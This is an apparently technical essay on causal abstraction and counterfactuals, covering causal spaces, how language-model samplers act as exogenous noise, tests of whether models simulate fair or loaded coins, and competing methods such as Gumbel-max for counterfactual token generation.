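Beckers and Halpern objected that a convenient choice of probabilities can make unrelated models match. Buchholz and colleagues reply that this can't happen with causal spaces, because the kernels are independent of the observational distribution. The reply is too strong for abstractions in general. For example, the constant map from the wire to the rainless weather model satisfies the conditions, so the weather model is an abstraction of the wire. Whatever anyone does to the wire, the map gives a dry day and a dry street,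 and setting the weather model to "no rain" or "dry street" gives the same result. The conditions don't cover interventions that make it rain, because κ never produces rain.

A perfect abstraction rules this out, as τ-abstraction does. Even then, the reply works partly by removing what Beckers and Halpern wanted to compare, which is how structural functions differ even when the noise distribution hides the difference. For example, a wire that could flip the bit but never does has the same causal space as a wire that can't flip it.

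### What an abstraction preserves

Buchholz and colleagues prove that composing two causal transformations gives another causal transformation if the first is an abstraction. Composition can fail when the first is not an abstraction. In their counterexample, Y = X1 + X2 + N_Y, where all the noise is standard normal. The first transformation embeds the model of X1 and Y in the full model by drawing X2 from its distribution given X1 and Y. The second merges X1 and X2 into their sum. When X1 is 1, the sum has mean 2 if Y is 3, but mean 1 if Y is 1. The composed transformation's summary of X1 therefore depends on Y, which violates admissibility.

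The low-level space and the two maps completely determine the high-level measure P′. They also determine the high-level kernels for components that ρ reaches, except at states that have total probability 0 under P′. In the weather example, rain has probability 0, so they don't determine the kernel for making it rain. If the abstraction is perfect, at most one high-level causal space fits.

Whether one exists depends on the low-level kernels. One exists if the summarised effect of setting a group of components depends only on the summary of the values they are set to. Setting the readings to (1, 3) has the same summarised effect as setting them to (3, 1) when the only other component is the parcel, but not once the printer reads the first scale. Englberger and Dhami's categorical definition restricts summaries in much the same way.

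Perfect abstractions never create causal effects. Park and colleagues distinguish an active effect, where setting some components changes the distribution of others, from a dormant one, which appears only in combination with further interventions. If one low-level group has neither kind of effect on another, the first group's high-level component has neither kind of effect on the second's. If a high-level effect is active, the corresponding low-level effect is active too. But an abstraction can remove effects. If X raised one reading and lowered the other by the same amount, X would have no effect on the average.

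Whether a model contains a dormant effect can also depend on which components it includes. Buchholz and colleagues give an example where M = X + N_M and Y = M − X + N_Y (they print N_X instead of X in the first equation, which would spoil the example). X affects Y both directly and through M, and these effects cancel, so a model of only X and Y contains no effect. In the full model, changing X while holding M fixed changes Y.

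Perfect abstractions also preserve sources. One group of components is a source of another if observing the first group's values has the same implications for the second as setting them. The parcel's weight is a source of the two readings, so it is also a source of their average. The readings are not a source of the weight, because observing an average of 3 suggests that X is about 2, whereas forcing the scales to show an average of 3 leaves the mean of X at 0.

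### Two worlds in one space

A causal space has no noise state to keep fixed, so it can't be used to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in the same run. Park and colleagues left counterfactuals to future work, though they tentatively proposed kernels with an extra argument for earlier observations.

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) instead gives every state two parts, one for the factual world and one for the counterfactual world. P is now a joint distribution over both worlds, and the kernels cover interventions in either world or in both. One additional axiom forbids causal effects between the worlds, so an intervention in one can't change the probabilities of events that concern only the other. Such an intervention can still change the dependence between outcomes in the two worlds, which encodes the space's counterfactual information.

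The table gives the noisy wire's kernel in three spaces, for the interventions X = 1 in the factual world and X = 0 in the counterfactual one.

| Output in the factual and counterfactual worlds | Flipping wire | Threshold wire | Independent worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In every column, the factual output is 1 with probability 0.9 and the counterfactual output is 1 with probability 0.1. An ordinary causal space contains only these two numbers. Park, Yang and Icard show how to build a counterfactual space from any SCM by using the same noise state in both worlds. This construction produces the first two columns. In the last column, each world has its own noise draw.

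Their framework also allows cases in between. In an invented example, a student attends a revision class and passes the exam. If the same student had another chance, with no intervention, the probability of passing would be 0.88. In an SCM it would be 1, because the same noise state always leads to the same result. Another student skips the class and fails. In the counterfactual world, this student would pass with probability 0.24 if forced to attend and 0.20 if they happened to attend. A standard counterfactual query in an SCM covers only the forced version.

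A counterfactual space is a causal space, so the definition of a causal transformation applies to it. We can use the same state map in each world and check the two routes as before. Like the earlier definitions based on counterfactual queries, this test distinguishes the voltage model from the threshold wire. A space with two worlds covers only pairs of outcomes, but Park, Yang and Icard also define spaces with any number of worlds.

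The modeller has to supply the extra information. An SCM generates it from its functions and noise, whereas a counterfactual space with ten components in each world has more than a million kernels. Park, Yang and Icard accept that nobody can check counterfactuals against reality without further assumptions, but they think a general theory is worth having because counterfactual thinking is so central to human reasoning.

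## A language model asked to toss a coin: treating the sampler as exogenous noise

A computer program generates a language model's randomness, so someone can hold the model's noise state fixed, unlike that of most natural systems. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A second program, the sampler, uses a random number to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose someone types "flip a coin" and the output is "Heads". In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) uses a version of causal abstraction to say when such an output counts as a simulated coin toss.

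### Tokens as variables

The prompt tokens are exogenous, because the user supplies them. Each output token also has an exogenous random number r_i, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The output tokens are endogenous, and the function for token i is

w_i = Sample(P(next token | w_1, …, w_{i−1}), r_i)

Here P contains the model's probabilities given all the earlier text, including its own output so far. The prompt and the random numbers together determine the whole output.

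A simple sampler compares r_i with thresholds, as the threshold wire did. If "Heads" has probability 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, it picks "Heads" when r_i is below 0.51 and "Tails" otherwise. Other samplers give each token the same probability as this one does but produce different counterfactuals, as *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out.

Most samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.51 for "Heads", 0.40 for "Tails", 0.06 for "The" and 0.03 for everything else. Top-2 sampling raises the first two to 0.56 and 0.44. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 also keeps "The", which gives 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06. These steps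 are deterministic, so they change the function but not the noise. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so r_i has no effect. Beam search compares several whole texts before choosing one, so it doesn't fit this one-token-at-a-time scheme as easily, and Simmons leaves it out.

An SCM has a fixed set of variables, but a language model's outputs vary in length because the model stops when it produces an end token. Simmons pads every later position with an empty token, up to the longest text that the model can handle or that the observer would read. The random numbers for those positions still exist but have no effect. Short prompts can also be padded, provided one specifies whether the padding can influence the output. In a conversation, the prompt for each reply is all the text so far.

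### An observer with three prompts

Simmons defines simulation by a language model only relative to an observer, who supplies a high-level model, a way of writing prompts and a way of reading the output. Two observers who read the same output differently can reach different conclusions, so the definition allows for researchers' disagreement about whether language models can simulate people.

In the observer's model of the coin, the exogenous variable S is the state of the coin before it lands, which is heads-causing or tails-causing with probability 0.5 each. The endogenous variable X is H if S is heads-causing and T if S is tails-causing.

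The observer knows three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin", and uses each with probability 1/3 whatever the value of S. The state map τ turns "Heads" into H and "Tails" into T. The model is a causal abstractive simulation of the coin for this observer if

M_O(P_O) = τ(M_L(P_L))

The left side is the result of pushing the distribution of S through the coin model M_O. The right side is the result of pushing the distribution of prompts and random numbers through the language model M_L and then applying τ. An approximate version requires only that the distance between the two sides be smaller than some ε, and does not specify the distance measure or the value of ε.

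Simmons works through several cases, each with the same token probabilities for all three prompts. The table adds the exact total variation distance from a fair coin.

| Token probabilities | Sampler | Probability of H | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Greedy | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Top-2 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| "Heads" 0.9, "Tails" 0.1 | Top-2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
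| "H" 0.5, "T" 0.5 | Top-2 | Undefined | Undefined |
| "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Top-2 | 0.5 | 0 |

These distributions are constructed and don't test a deployed model. Simmons did run the first two, and measured distances of 0.500 and 0.0106, with an uncertainty of 0.003 on the second.

Greedy decoding always picks the more probable outcome, so even a tiny bias towards heads gives heads on every toss. With probabilities of exactly 0.5, it would still give the same result every time unless it broke the tie at random. In the 0.9/0.1 case the model's probabilities are themselves biased, and the sampler can only reduce that bias. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. Going from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and the coin still lands heads 75 per cent of the time.

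The model that outputs "H" and "T" fails only because τ has no entry for these tokens. If the observer adds them to τ, the model passes. If the observer counts them as a third outcome, "no result", the distance is 1, which is worse than for greedy decoding. Testers face the same choice in practice. Suppose a model outputs "Heads" in 40 per cent of runs, "Tails" in 40 per cent and a refusal in the rest. The distance is 0 if the tester leaves out the refusals and 0.2 if the tester counts them as a third outcome.

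### What the averages hide

In the successful case, each prompt contributes 1/3 · 1/2 to the probability of heads, and the three contributions add up to 1/2. But the observer never intervenes, and unrelated models can pass a test without interventions, as the wire and the weather did. A model that answered "Heads" or "Tails" with equal probability to every prompt, including a question about the capital of France, would also pass.

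The criterion also averages over prompts before making any comparison. Suppose a model always outputs "Heads" after "flip a coin", always outputs "Tails" after "toss a coin", and is fair after "simulate a coin". If the three prompts are equally likely, the overall probability of heads is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, so the model passes even though its output is deterministic for two of them.

Requiring a match in every noise state wouldn't rule out the 0.9/0.1 model. We can label each low-level noise state heads-causing if the output is "Heads" and tails-causing if it is "Tails". With no interventions to account for, this labelling is a valid noise map for any model in the table that samples "Heads" and "Tails", including the 0.9/0.1 model. That model fails only because the map gives S the wrong distribution.

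Simmons's definition includes interventions, such as placing the coin heads up, and the observer can use different prompts for them, but it also averages over the interventions. Suppose the observer places the coin heads up half the time and tails up the other half, and the model always outputs the opposite face. Both sides of the equation are then 50/50, so the model passes even though every output is wrong. A useful test has to compare the two routes after each intervention separately, as an exact transformation does.

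### Loaded coins and forced tokens

One such test is to state in the prompt that the coin is loaded. The observer's model needs a new endogenous variable B for the coin's bias, with X = H whenever a uniform noise value is below B. The intervention do(B=0.9) then corresponds to a prompt stating that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. (Prompts are exogenous in Simmons's SCM, so strictly the intervention should be on an added endogenous variable that copies the prompt.) A language model that tosses a fair coin whatever the stated bias passes at B = 0.5, but its probability of heads is off by 0.4 at B = 0.9.

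Another test forces an earlier token. Suppose the model outputs two tosses. For a fair coin, do(X1=H) leaves the second toss at 50/50. At the low level, the tester writes "Heads" as the first output token and lets the model continue. A model that picks its first toss fairly and then always alternates would give the right probabilities for each toss on its own, but after a forced "Heads" its second toss would always be "Tails", which is a distance of 0.5 from the fair coin's distribution.

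For a fixed prompt, forcing a token affects the later tokens exactly as the same token would if the model had produced it, because the random numbers are independent and later tokens depend only on the text. The test therefore takes little compute, since one can read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities. This also limits what the model can simulate, because in some processes forcing an outcome and observing it have different effects. Suppose a coin's bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the first toss lands heads, the coin probably favours heads, and the next toss is heads with probability 2/3. If someone instead places the coin heads up by hand, that gives no evidence about the bias, and the probability stays at 1/2.

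A language model that outputs only the tosses can't match the coin both with and without interventions. To match it without interventions, the model has to follow "Heads" with "Heads" 2/3 of the time. It will do the same after a forced "Heads", where the coin's probability is 1/2, so it is off by 1/6. The model can match both if it first writes down a randomly drawn bias and then makes each toss depend only on that number. The coin's hidden cause is then an earlier token, which τ can drop.

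The right response to earlier flips depends on whether the observer takes the coin's bias as known. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that flips shown in the prompt outweigh an explicit statement of the coin's bias. This is a mistake if the coin has the stated bias, but learning from the flips is correct if the bias is unknown. *BayesBench* (2026) uses separate prompts for a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. The model answers with the letter A or B, and the experimenters vary which letter stands for heads so that a tendency to choose one letter isn't mistaken for a biased coin.

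### Measured coin tosses

Several groups have tested how well real models follow a requested bias. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for a 0 or a 1, with the probability of a 1 set to each of 101 values from 0 to 1. They made 100 separate calls for each value and added up the 101 total variation distances. A perfect sampler would score about 3, since 100 tosses rarely give exactly the requested share of 1s. Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.4, an average error of about 0.25 per value, when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1. With the best of four phrasings, which gave both probabilities, it scored 12.5, or about 0.12 per value. The best phrasing differed from model to model, so an observer's choice of prompts matters. Having the models reason at length before answering did not reliably help.

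Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, including a coin that should give 1 with probability 0.7. In 1,000 separate calls, only Llama 4 Scout passed the statistical test for the coin. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were each off by 0.32. A model that always answered 1 would be off by about 0.30, varying slightly with the study's random reference sample, so these two probably answered 1 in nearly every call. Greedy decoding would produce a similar result, but the study used a temperature of 1.

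The models did better when they produced all 1,000 numbers in one response. GPT-5.2's error fell to 0.08, and three models passed. But each number in a long response can depend on the ones before it, so the tosses may not be independent even when the share of 1s is right. Gu, De and colleagues (*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a long list of random digits, and its output repeated every ten values. When they made a separate call for each digit and showed the model only its previous answer, successive digits were strongly correlated. Both results suggest that forced-token tests would find errors that a count of heads and tails misses.

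Reading a model's probabilities directly shows whether the fault lies in them or in the sampler. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Sample What You Say* for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. When asked for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Sampling noise can't explain this error, because the probability was read before any sample was drawn. This is the 0.9/0.1 case in a real model, and changing the sampler helps about as little. On 100 targets of other kinds, choosing the best temperature separately for each one removed only 19 per cent of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would have.

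Retraining worked better. Arabi and colleagues rewarded the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised it for those it produced too often. This removed 36 per cent of the error on the same 100 targets, which came from families of distributions not in the training data. The coin's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times too high.

Some of the bias seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 3 7B for a random digit, without reasoning first. The version without this training gave each digit a probability between 6 and 14 per cent, while the reasoning version gave 69 per cent to the digit 3. Their total variation distances from a uniform distribution are about 0.11 and 0.65, respectively.

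An opponent who learns such biases can exploit them. In another of their tests, a model guards four servers and inspects one at random on each request. If it inspected each server with equal probability, an attacker would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never inspected one of the servers, so an attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Models released since these studies may do better or worse.

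### Putting the random number in the prompt

Models do much better when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to the prompt and asked the model to use it. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters then passed the statistical tests for random digits and a normal distribution. The models worked out a rule, such as dividing the interval into ten equal parts, and applied it to the number.

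Putting a random number in the prompt moves the noise out of the sampler, where the observer can't see it, and into the prompt, where the observer chooses it. For a coin, the observer can now specify a noise map in advance, under which S is heads-causing if the number is below 0.5. If the prompt contains 0.64, the output should be "Tails", and a single "Heads" is an error. The observer can therefore check the simulation run by run, instead of estimating a distribution from hundreds of calls.

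Researchers agree less about whether a model can supply its own random number. Gu and colleagues found that models asked to invent a seed favour certain seeds, which brings the bias back. But *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports nearly ideal results, at least for highly capable models, when the prompt tells the model to generate a random string and then convert it into an outcome by a fixed rule.

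The length of the string may explain the difference. If a model outputs "Heads" with probability 0.9, and we count ten independent tosses as heads when the number of tails is even, the probability of heads is (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 0.55, because the result depends on ten random numbers instead of one. Consistent with this, *String Seed of Thought* found that longer reasoning gave better randomness. But the method relies on the tokens varying independently, so a longer string doesn't help if the model produces the same one every time.

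## The same language model run on a different prompt: which noise representation is right

Suppose someone asks a language model for its favourite colour and it outputs "Blue". What would it have output if asked for its favourite food instead? *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) opens with this example and defends the simplest method, which is to run the model on the new prompt. Nobody disputes this method when the sampler always takes the most probable token, because the output is then a function of the prompt.

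When a language model's tokens are sampled at random, one could rerun the model with the same random numbers and change only the prompt. This requires a rule for turning random numbers into tokens, and the model's probabilities don't determine which rule to use.

### Same probabilities, opposite answers

Reduce the prompt to a bit X and the output to a bit Y, and suppose that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever X is. Two SCMs with these probabilities, each with a fair coin U as its noise, are:

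Copy or invert: Y = X if U = 0, and Y = 1 − X if U = 1

Ignore the prompt: Y = U

Suppose X and Y were both 1. In the copy-or-invert model, U must have been 0, so Y copied X, and a prompt of 0 would certainly have given Y = 0. In the other model, U must have been 1, so a prompt of 0 would certainly have given Y = 1. As with the flipping wire and the threshold wire, counting outputs can't distinguish the two models.

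This is a special case of an example from Beckers, in which the noise variable has four values that make the model copy the prompt, invert it, always output 0 or always output 1. Copying and inverting have probability c each, and the two constant outputs have probability 1/2 − c each. Y is still 1 half the time for either prompt. If a run has X = 1 and Y = 1, the noise must be "copy" or "always 1", which have a total probability of 1/2. Of these, only "copy" would have given Y = 0 for a prompt of 0, so the probability of that outcome is c divided by 1/2, or 2c, which can be any number from 0 to 1 depending on c.

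### Two ways to pick a token

Inverse-transform sampling extends the threshold wire to a whole vocabulary. It puts the tokens in a fixed order and gives each one a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the token's probability. It then draws one random number u from that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains u.

The Gumbel-max construction draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. If token t has probability p_t, its score is

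log p_t + g_t

and the token with the highest score wins. The numbers g_t are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−exp(−x)).

Token t has the highest score when its value of exp(−score) is the smallest. This value equals exp(−g_t)/p_t. Since exp(−g_t) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, exp(−g_t)/p_t follows one with rate p_t. Among independent exponential variables, each is the smallest with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The rates here are the token probabilities, which sum to 1, so token t has the highest score with probability p_t.

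With either method, one answers a counterfactual question by keeping the random numbers and replacing the token probabilities with those for the new text.

Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in 2019. Under this property, another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* gives an example in which the tokens "A" and "B" have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the sampler picks "A". If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the output must remain "A". Gumbel-max ensures this because, with the same noise, the score of "A" rises and that of "B" falls.

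With only two tokens, inverse-transform sampling gives the same answers as Gumbel-max. With three, the methods can differ. Suppose the new prompt changes the probabilities of A, B and C from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the original token was B. The probabilities of B and C have both grown by a factor of 1.5, so Gumbel-max keeps B. Under inverse-transform sampling, B's interval moves from (1/3, 2/3) to (0, 1/2). Because the original token was B, the uniform draw u lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Half of that range now belongs to C, so the token changes to C with probability 1/2.

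For each original token, the table gives the probability that the new token is B, including when the two runs use independent noise.

| Original token | Gumbel-max | Inverse transform | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every column averages 1/2 because B has probability 1/2 under the new prompt with any noise representation. The columns describe three couplings of the old and new distributions. The probability that both draws give the same token is 2/3 with Gumbel-max, 1/2 with inverse-transform sampling and 1/3 with independent noise. No coupling can make this probability higher than 2/3, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/3.

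The answers from inverse-transform sampling also depend on the order of the tokens. If the order were B, A, C, B's interval would grow from [0, 1/3] to [0, 1/2], so a sampled B would never change to another token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) rejects the method because the order of a vocabulary is arbitrary.

Ravfogel and colleagues support Gumbel-max with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The model adds independent noise from a common distribution to each option's fixed score and chooses the option with the highest total. With more than two options, the noise must be Gumbel for the model to reproduce the usual token probabilities. But this makes Gumbel-max unique only among mechanisms of Thurstone's form. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms also satisfy counterfactual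 stability and can give different counterfactuals, and they describe their use of Thurstone's model as an appeal to precedent.

### Replaying the noise in real models

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* applies Gumbel-max to two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The method stores the state of the random number generator and recreates the random numbers as needed, because storing one number per vocabulary token at every position would take a lot of memory.

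In one test, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, Maeve sailed the same seas in search of the same island, but wished for her lost love and got a happy ending. Removing "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the story's last few words.

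The researchers also generated answers to 2,000 questions, changed one random token in each half of every answer, and regenerated the text after each change. With both models, the new text was closer to the original when they kept the Gumbel noise than when they drew new noise. In a test on Llama, inverse-transform sampling gave results between these two. Keeping the noise still gave closer text when the sampler discarded unlikely tokens, although counterfactual stability is then no longer guaranteed. For example, the original token can drop out of the top k even though its probability has risen.

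Another experiment looked for bias in fictional census records. In the records Llama generated, men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the income with the original noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

The number of people whose income stays the same depends on the coupling, but the average change in income doesn't, because it compares two distributions that one could estimate from fresh runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a bias in the model, but weaker evidence about what any particular fictional person would have earned.

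Ravfogel and colleagues keep the prompt and alter the model. They start from sentences whose noise was not recorded, so they have to infer it. At each position, their algorithm draws a score for the observed token, draws lower scores for all the other tokens, and subtracts the log probabilities to recover the noise. Many noise states could have produced the same sentence, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals. But the unaltered model would reproduce the sentence exactly from any of these noise states, so any difference comes from the alteration. In a fresh run, a difference could also come from the new noise.

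They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They tested it on 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings unrelated to the edit, and the typical distance between the original and counterfactual text was 10 to 15 per cent. For 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 per cent of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, such as in one sentence where the Louvre's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a Pope Hadrian. The edit clearly had side effects, but the measured amount of changed text depends partly on the choice of Gumbel noise.

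### A fresh run as the counterfactual

Beckers avoids choosing a noise mechanism by using a nondeterministic causal model, which has no noise variables. Each endogenous variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, with no further explanation of the randomness. In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them changes, the variable gets a new random value from its distribution given the causes' counterfactual values.

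For a language model, this rule leads to a theorem. If the actual prompt x gave the output y, then for any different prompt x*,

P(output would have been y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The right side is the ordinary probability that the model outputs y* when run on x*. The theorem holds because every output token depends directly on all the text before it, including the prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changes a direct cause of every output token, so the rule redraws them all. In the two-bit example, the answer is 1/2.

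If we change a token within the output, then by the same reasoning we keep the earlier tokens and sample all the later ones again. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* uses this procedure as a baseline and calls it interventional, not counterfactual.

The theorem doesn't hold for every random process. One counterexample is a weather model in which each day depends only on the day before. If Monday's weather had been different but Tuesday's had turned out the same, Wednesday's only direct cause would be unchanged, so Wednesday would keep its actual weather.

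A noise representation can also produce the fresh-run answer if the sampler has a separate, independent random number for every text it might have to continue. What happened after one prompt then gives no information about what would have happened after another. In the example with four noise values, this corresponds to c = 1/4. This independence is central to Beckers's *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, which argues that if a model leaves out no causes, the outcomes under different settings of those causes must be independent. So fresh runs are one particular coupling, although Beckers regards such noise variables as mathematical devices that don't correspond to anything real.

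### The program or the idealised model

Ordinary computers use a starting value called a seed, such as the time at which the program ran, to calculate numbers that look random but aren't. Beckers's literal interpretation of a language model includes this calculation. The idealised interpretation ignores it and treats each token as truly random.

Beckers objects to the literal interpretation. Suppose the seed depends on the time, and someone ran the model on Tuesday. Given another prompt, the model could then have written something entirely different on Tuesday than on Wednesday, but people who ask about another prompt don't intend the day to matter. He adds that theorists of programming languages usually treat a random draw as a basic operation and ignore how the computer performs it. In his view, Gumbel-max fits neither interpretation, because using it means including the sampler in the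 causal model while assuming that one can replace the sampler without changing the language model.

This argument is convincing for someone using a commercial chatbot, who can't see the seed and has no reason to care about it. It is less convincing for a developer who has stored the seed and wants to know whether a failure would still have occurred if one word of the prompt had been different. That question is about what the actual program would do with the stored seed, so a run with a new seed doesn't answer it.

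The fresh-run rule also lets an irrelevant change to the prompt sharply alter the counterfactual probabilities. Beckers describes a variable that is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 1,000, whatever the value of its cause. Suppose a language model picks such a number and outputs 1. The counterfactual output is certain to be 1 if the prompt stays the same, but changing one irrelevant word lowers the probability of a 1 to 1 in 1,000, even though the change has no effect on the model's probabilities. Counterfactual stability would keep the output at 1 after this change.

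### Stability without noise variables

Beckers treats stability as a preference that suits some purposes. Stability is unhelpful for explaining an output, for instance, because a good explanation often identifies a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output. When stability is useful, his framework imposes it by removing every value that stability rules out, rescaling the probabilities of the remaining values and drawing from them. This requires only the model's probabilities, so it works with any sampler.

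Beckers compares this rule with Gumbel-max in a case where the probabilities of A, B and C change from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0, 0.6). If the original output was B, stability rules out neither A nor C, so his rule gives C a probability of 0.6, while Gumbel-max gives it 0.65. In terms of the race, A and C both finished after B, which makes their times proportionally closer together, so C's larger gain in speed has more effect. Beckers objects that neither stability nor the observation justifies the extra 0.05.

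Stability indeed doesn't require it, but working out the other cases reveals a problem with his own rule. The table gives the probability that the new output is C.

| Original output | How often it occurs | Fresh run | Gumbel-max | Beckers's stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

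The new prompt gives C 60 per cent of the time, so a counterfactual method should give C 60 per cent of the time on average. The stable rule gives 72 per cent because it makes C more likely after an original C without making it less likely after the other outputs. The rule therefore doesn't correspond to any coupling of the two distributions, and a researcher who averaged its results over many outputs would overestimate the effect of the new prompt.

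### Comparing models with fewer samples

Shared noise can be useful whether or not it reveals what would really have happened. Beckers notes that Benz and colleagues (2025) use it to compare language models with fewer samples. In an invented example of why this works, two models answer a question correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose two models answer correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. If their noise is independent, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.6·0.4 + 0.7·0.3 = 0.45. If they instead share a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and are correct when u is below 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, their scores differ only when u is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the variance is 0.1·0.9 = 0.09. The average difference is 0.1 in both cases, but with shared noise, estimating it equally precisely takes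 a fifth as many runs.

A poor coupling makes the comparison noisier. If the weaker model were correct when u is below 0.6 and the stronger one when u is above 0.3, the variance of the difference between their scores would rise to 0.69.

This is a good reason to share noise in an evaluation, but it doesn't settle the counterfactual question. The average difference is the same for every coupling, so a researcher can choose whichever has the lowest variance. Beckers also points out that the comparisons by Benz and colleagues involve questions with few sensible answers, so one can estimate the probabilities of those answers by running each model repeatedly. If the answer is a single token and its probability is available, one doesn't need to sample.

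### No noise variables, no noise map

The run-by-run definition of abstraction requires a noise map. If the high-level model is nondeterministic in Beckers's sense, it has no noise states, so no such map can exist. The two levels can still agree in distribution after every intervention. By the theorem, if both levels treat a language model's tokens as irreducibly random, the model's output distributions for all prompts also determine the counterfactuals about different prompts.

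Omitting the noise from only the high-level model doesn't work, because the two models can then agree after every intervention but disagree on a counterfactual. Suppose the low-level model copies or inverts its prompt, depending on the noise, and the high-level model gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/2 whatever the prompt. After a run with prompt X = 1 and output Y = 1, the low-level model implies that a prompt of 0 would certainly have given 0, while the high-level model gives this a probability of 1/2.

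Omitting the noise at both levels can also cause a mismatch. Suppose a high-level model of a coin toss treats the prompts "flip a coin" and "toss a coin" as the same request, and the output for "flip a coin" was "Heads". If the prompt had been "toss a coin" instead, the low-level output would be a fresh toss, because the prompt has changed. At the high level, the request hasn't changed, so the rule keeps the actual result and the output would certainly be heads. The insurance example had a similar mismatch for customers who already had a cheap plan.

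One could avoid this mismatch by comparing only counterfactuals that change the high-level request. This is enough if the high-level output depends directly on the request. In a longer high-level chain, an intermediate variable might keep its value even though the underlying text has changed, and the mismatch would return.

### A random summary of a deterministic model

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* argues that leaving out high-level noise can be unavoidable, even if the low-level model is deterministic once its inputs are fixed.

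For example, suppose a variable U is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and an outcome Y equals U. Suppose also that the system has no finer distinctions than these three values. A high-level variable Z records only whether U is 1. When U isn't 1, Y is 2 or 3 with equal probability, so Z doesn't determine Y.

No realistic hidden variable can make the high-level model deterministic, although adding a hidden variable is the usual remedy. The added variable, W, would determine whether Y is 2 or 3. But the paper requires the variables in a realistic model to represent real properties that can occur in any combination, so W could take either of its values when U is 1. This would divide the state U = 1 into two real possibilities, which contradicts the assumption that U already makes the finest distinctions.

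The argument depends heavily on the requirement that all combinations be possible. Without it, W could have no value when U is 1, and the high-level model could be an ordinary SCM. The argument also assumes that a finest level of description exists. The paper acknowledges that someone could deny this, but says it would be unwise to base a whole theory of counterfactuals on that denial.

The paper then considers extending causal abstraction so that the high-level model can be irreducibly random while the low-level model remains an SCM. To answer a high-level counterfactual question, one would translate it into a low-level question and calculate the answer there. This requires two sets of probabilities, one for the low-level states that could underlie each high-level state and one for the low-level interventions that could carry out each high-level intervention. In the example, suppose U was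 1 and we ask what Y would have been if Z had recorded that U was not 1. If 2 and 3 are equally likely replacements, Y would have been 2 or 3 with probability 1/2 each.

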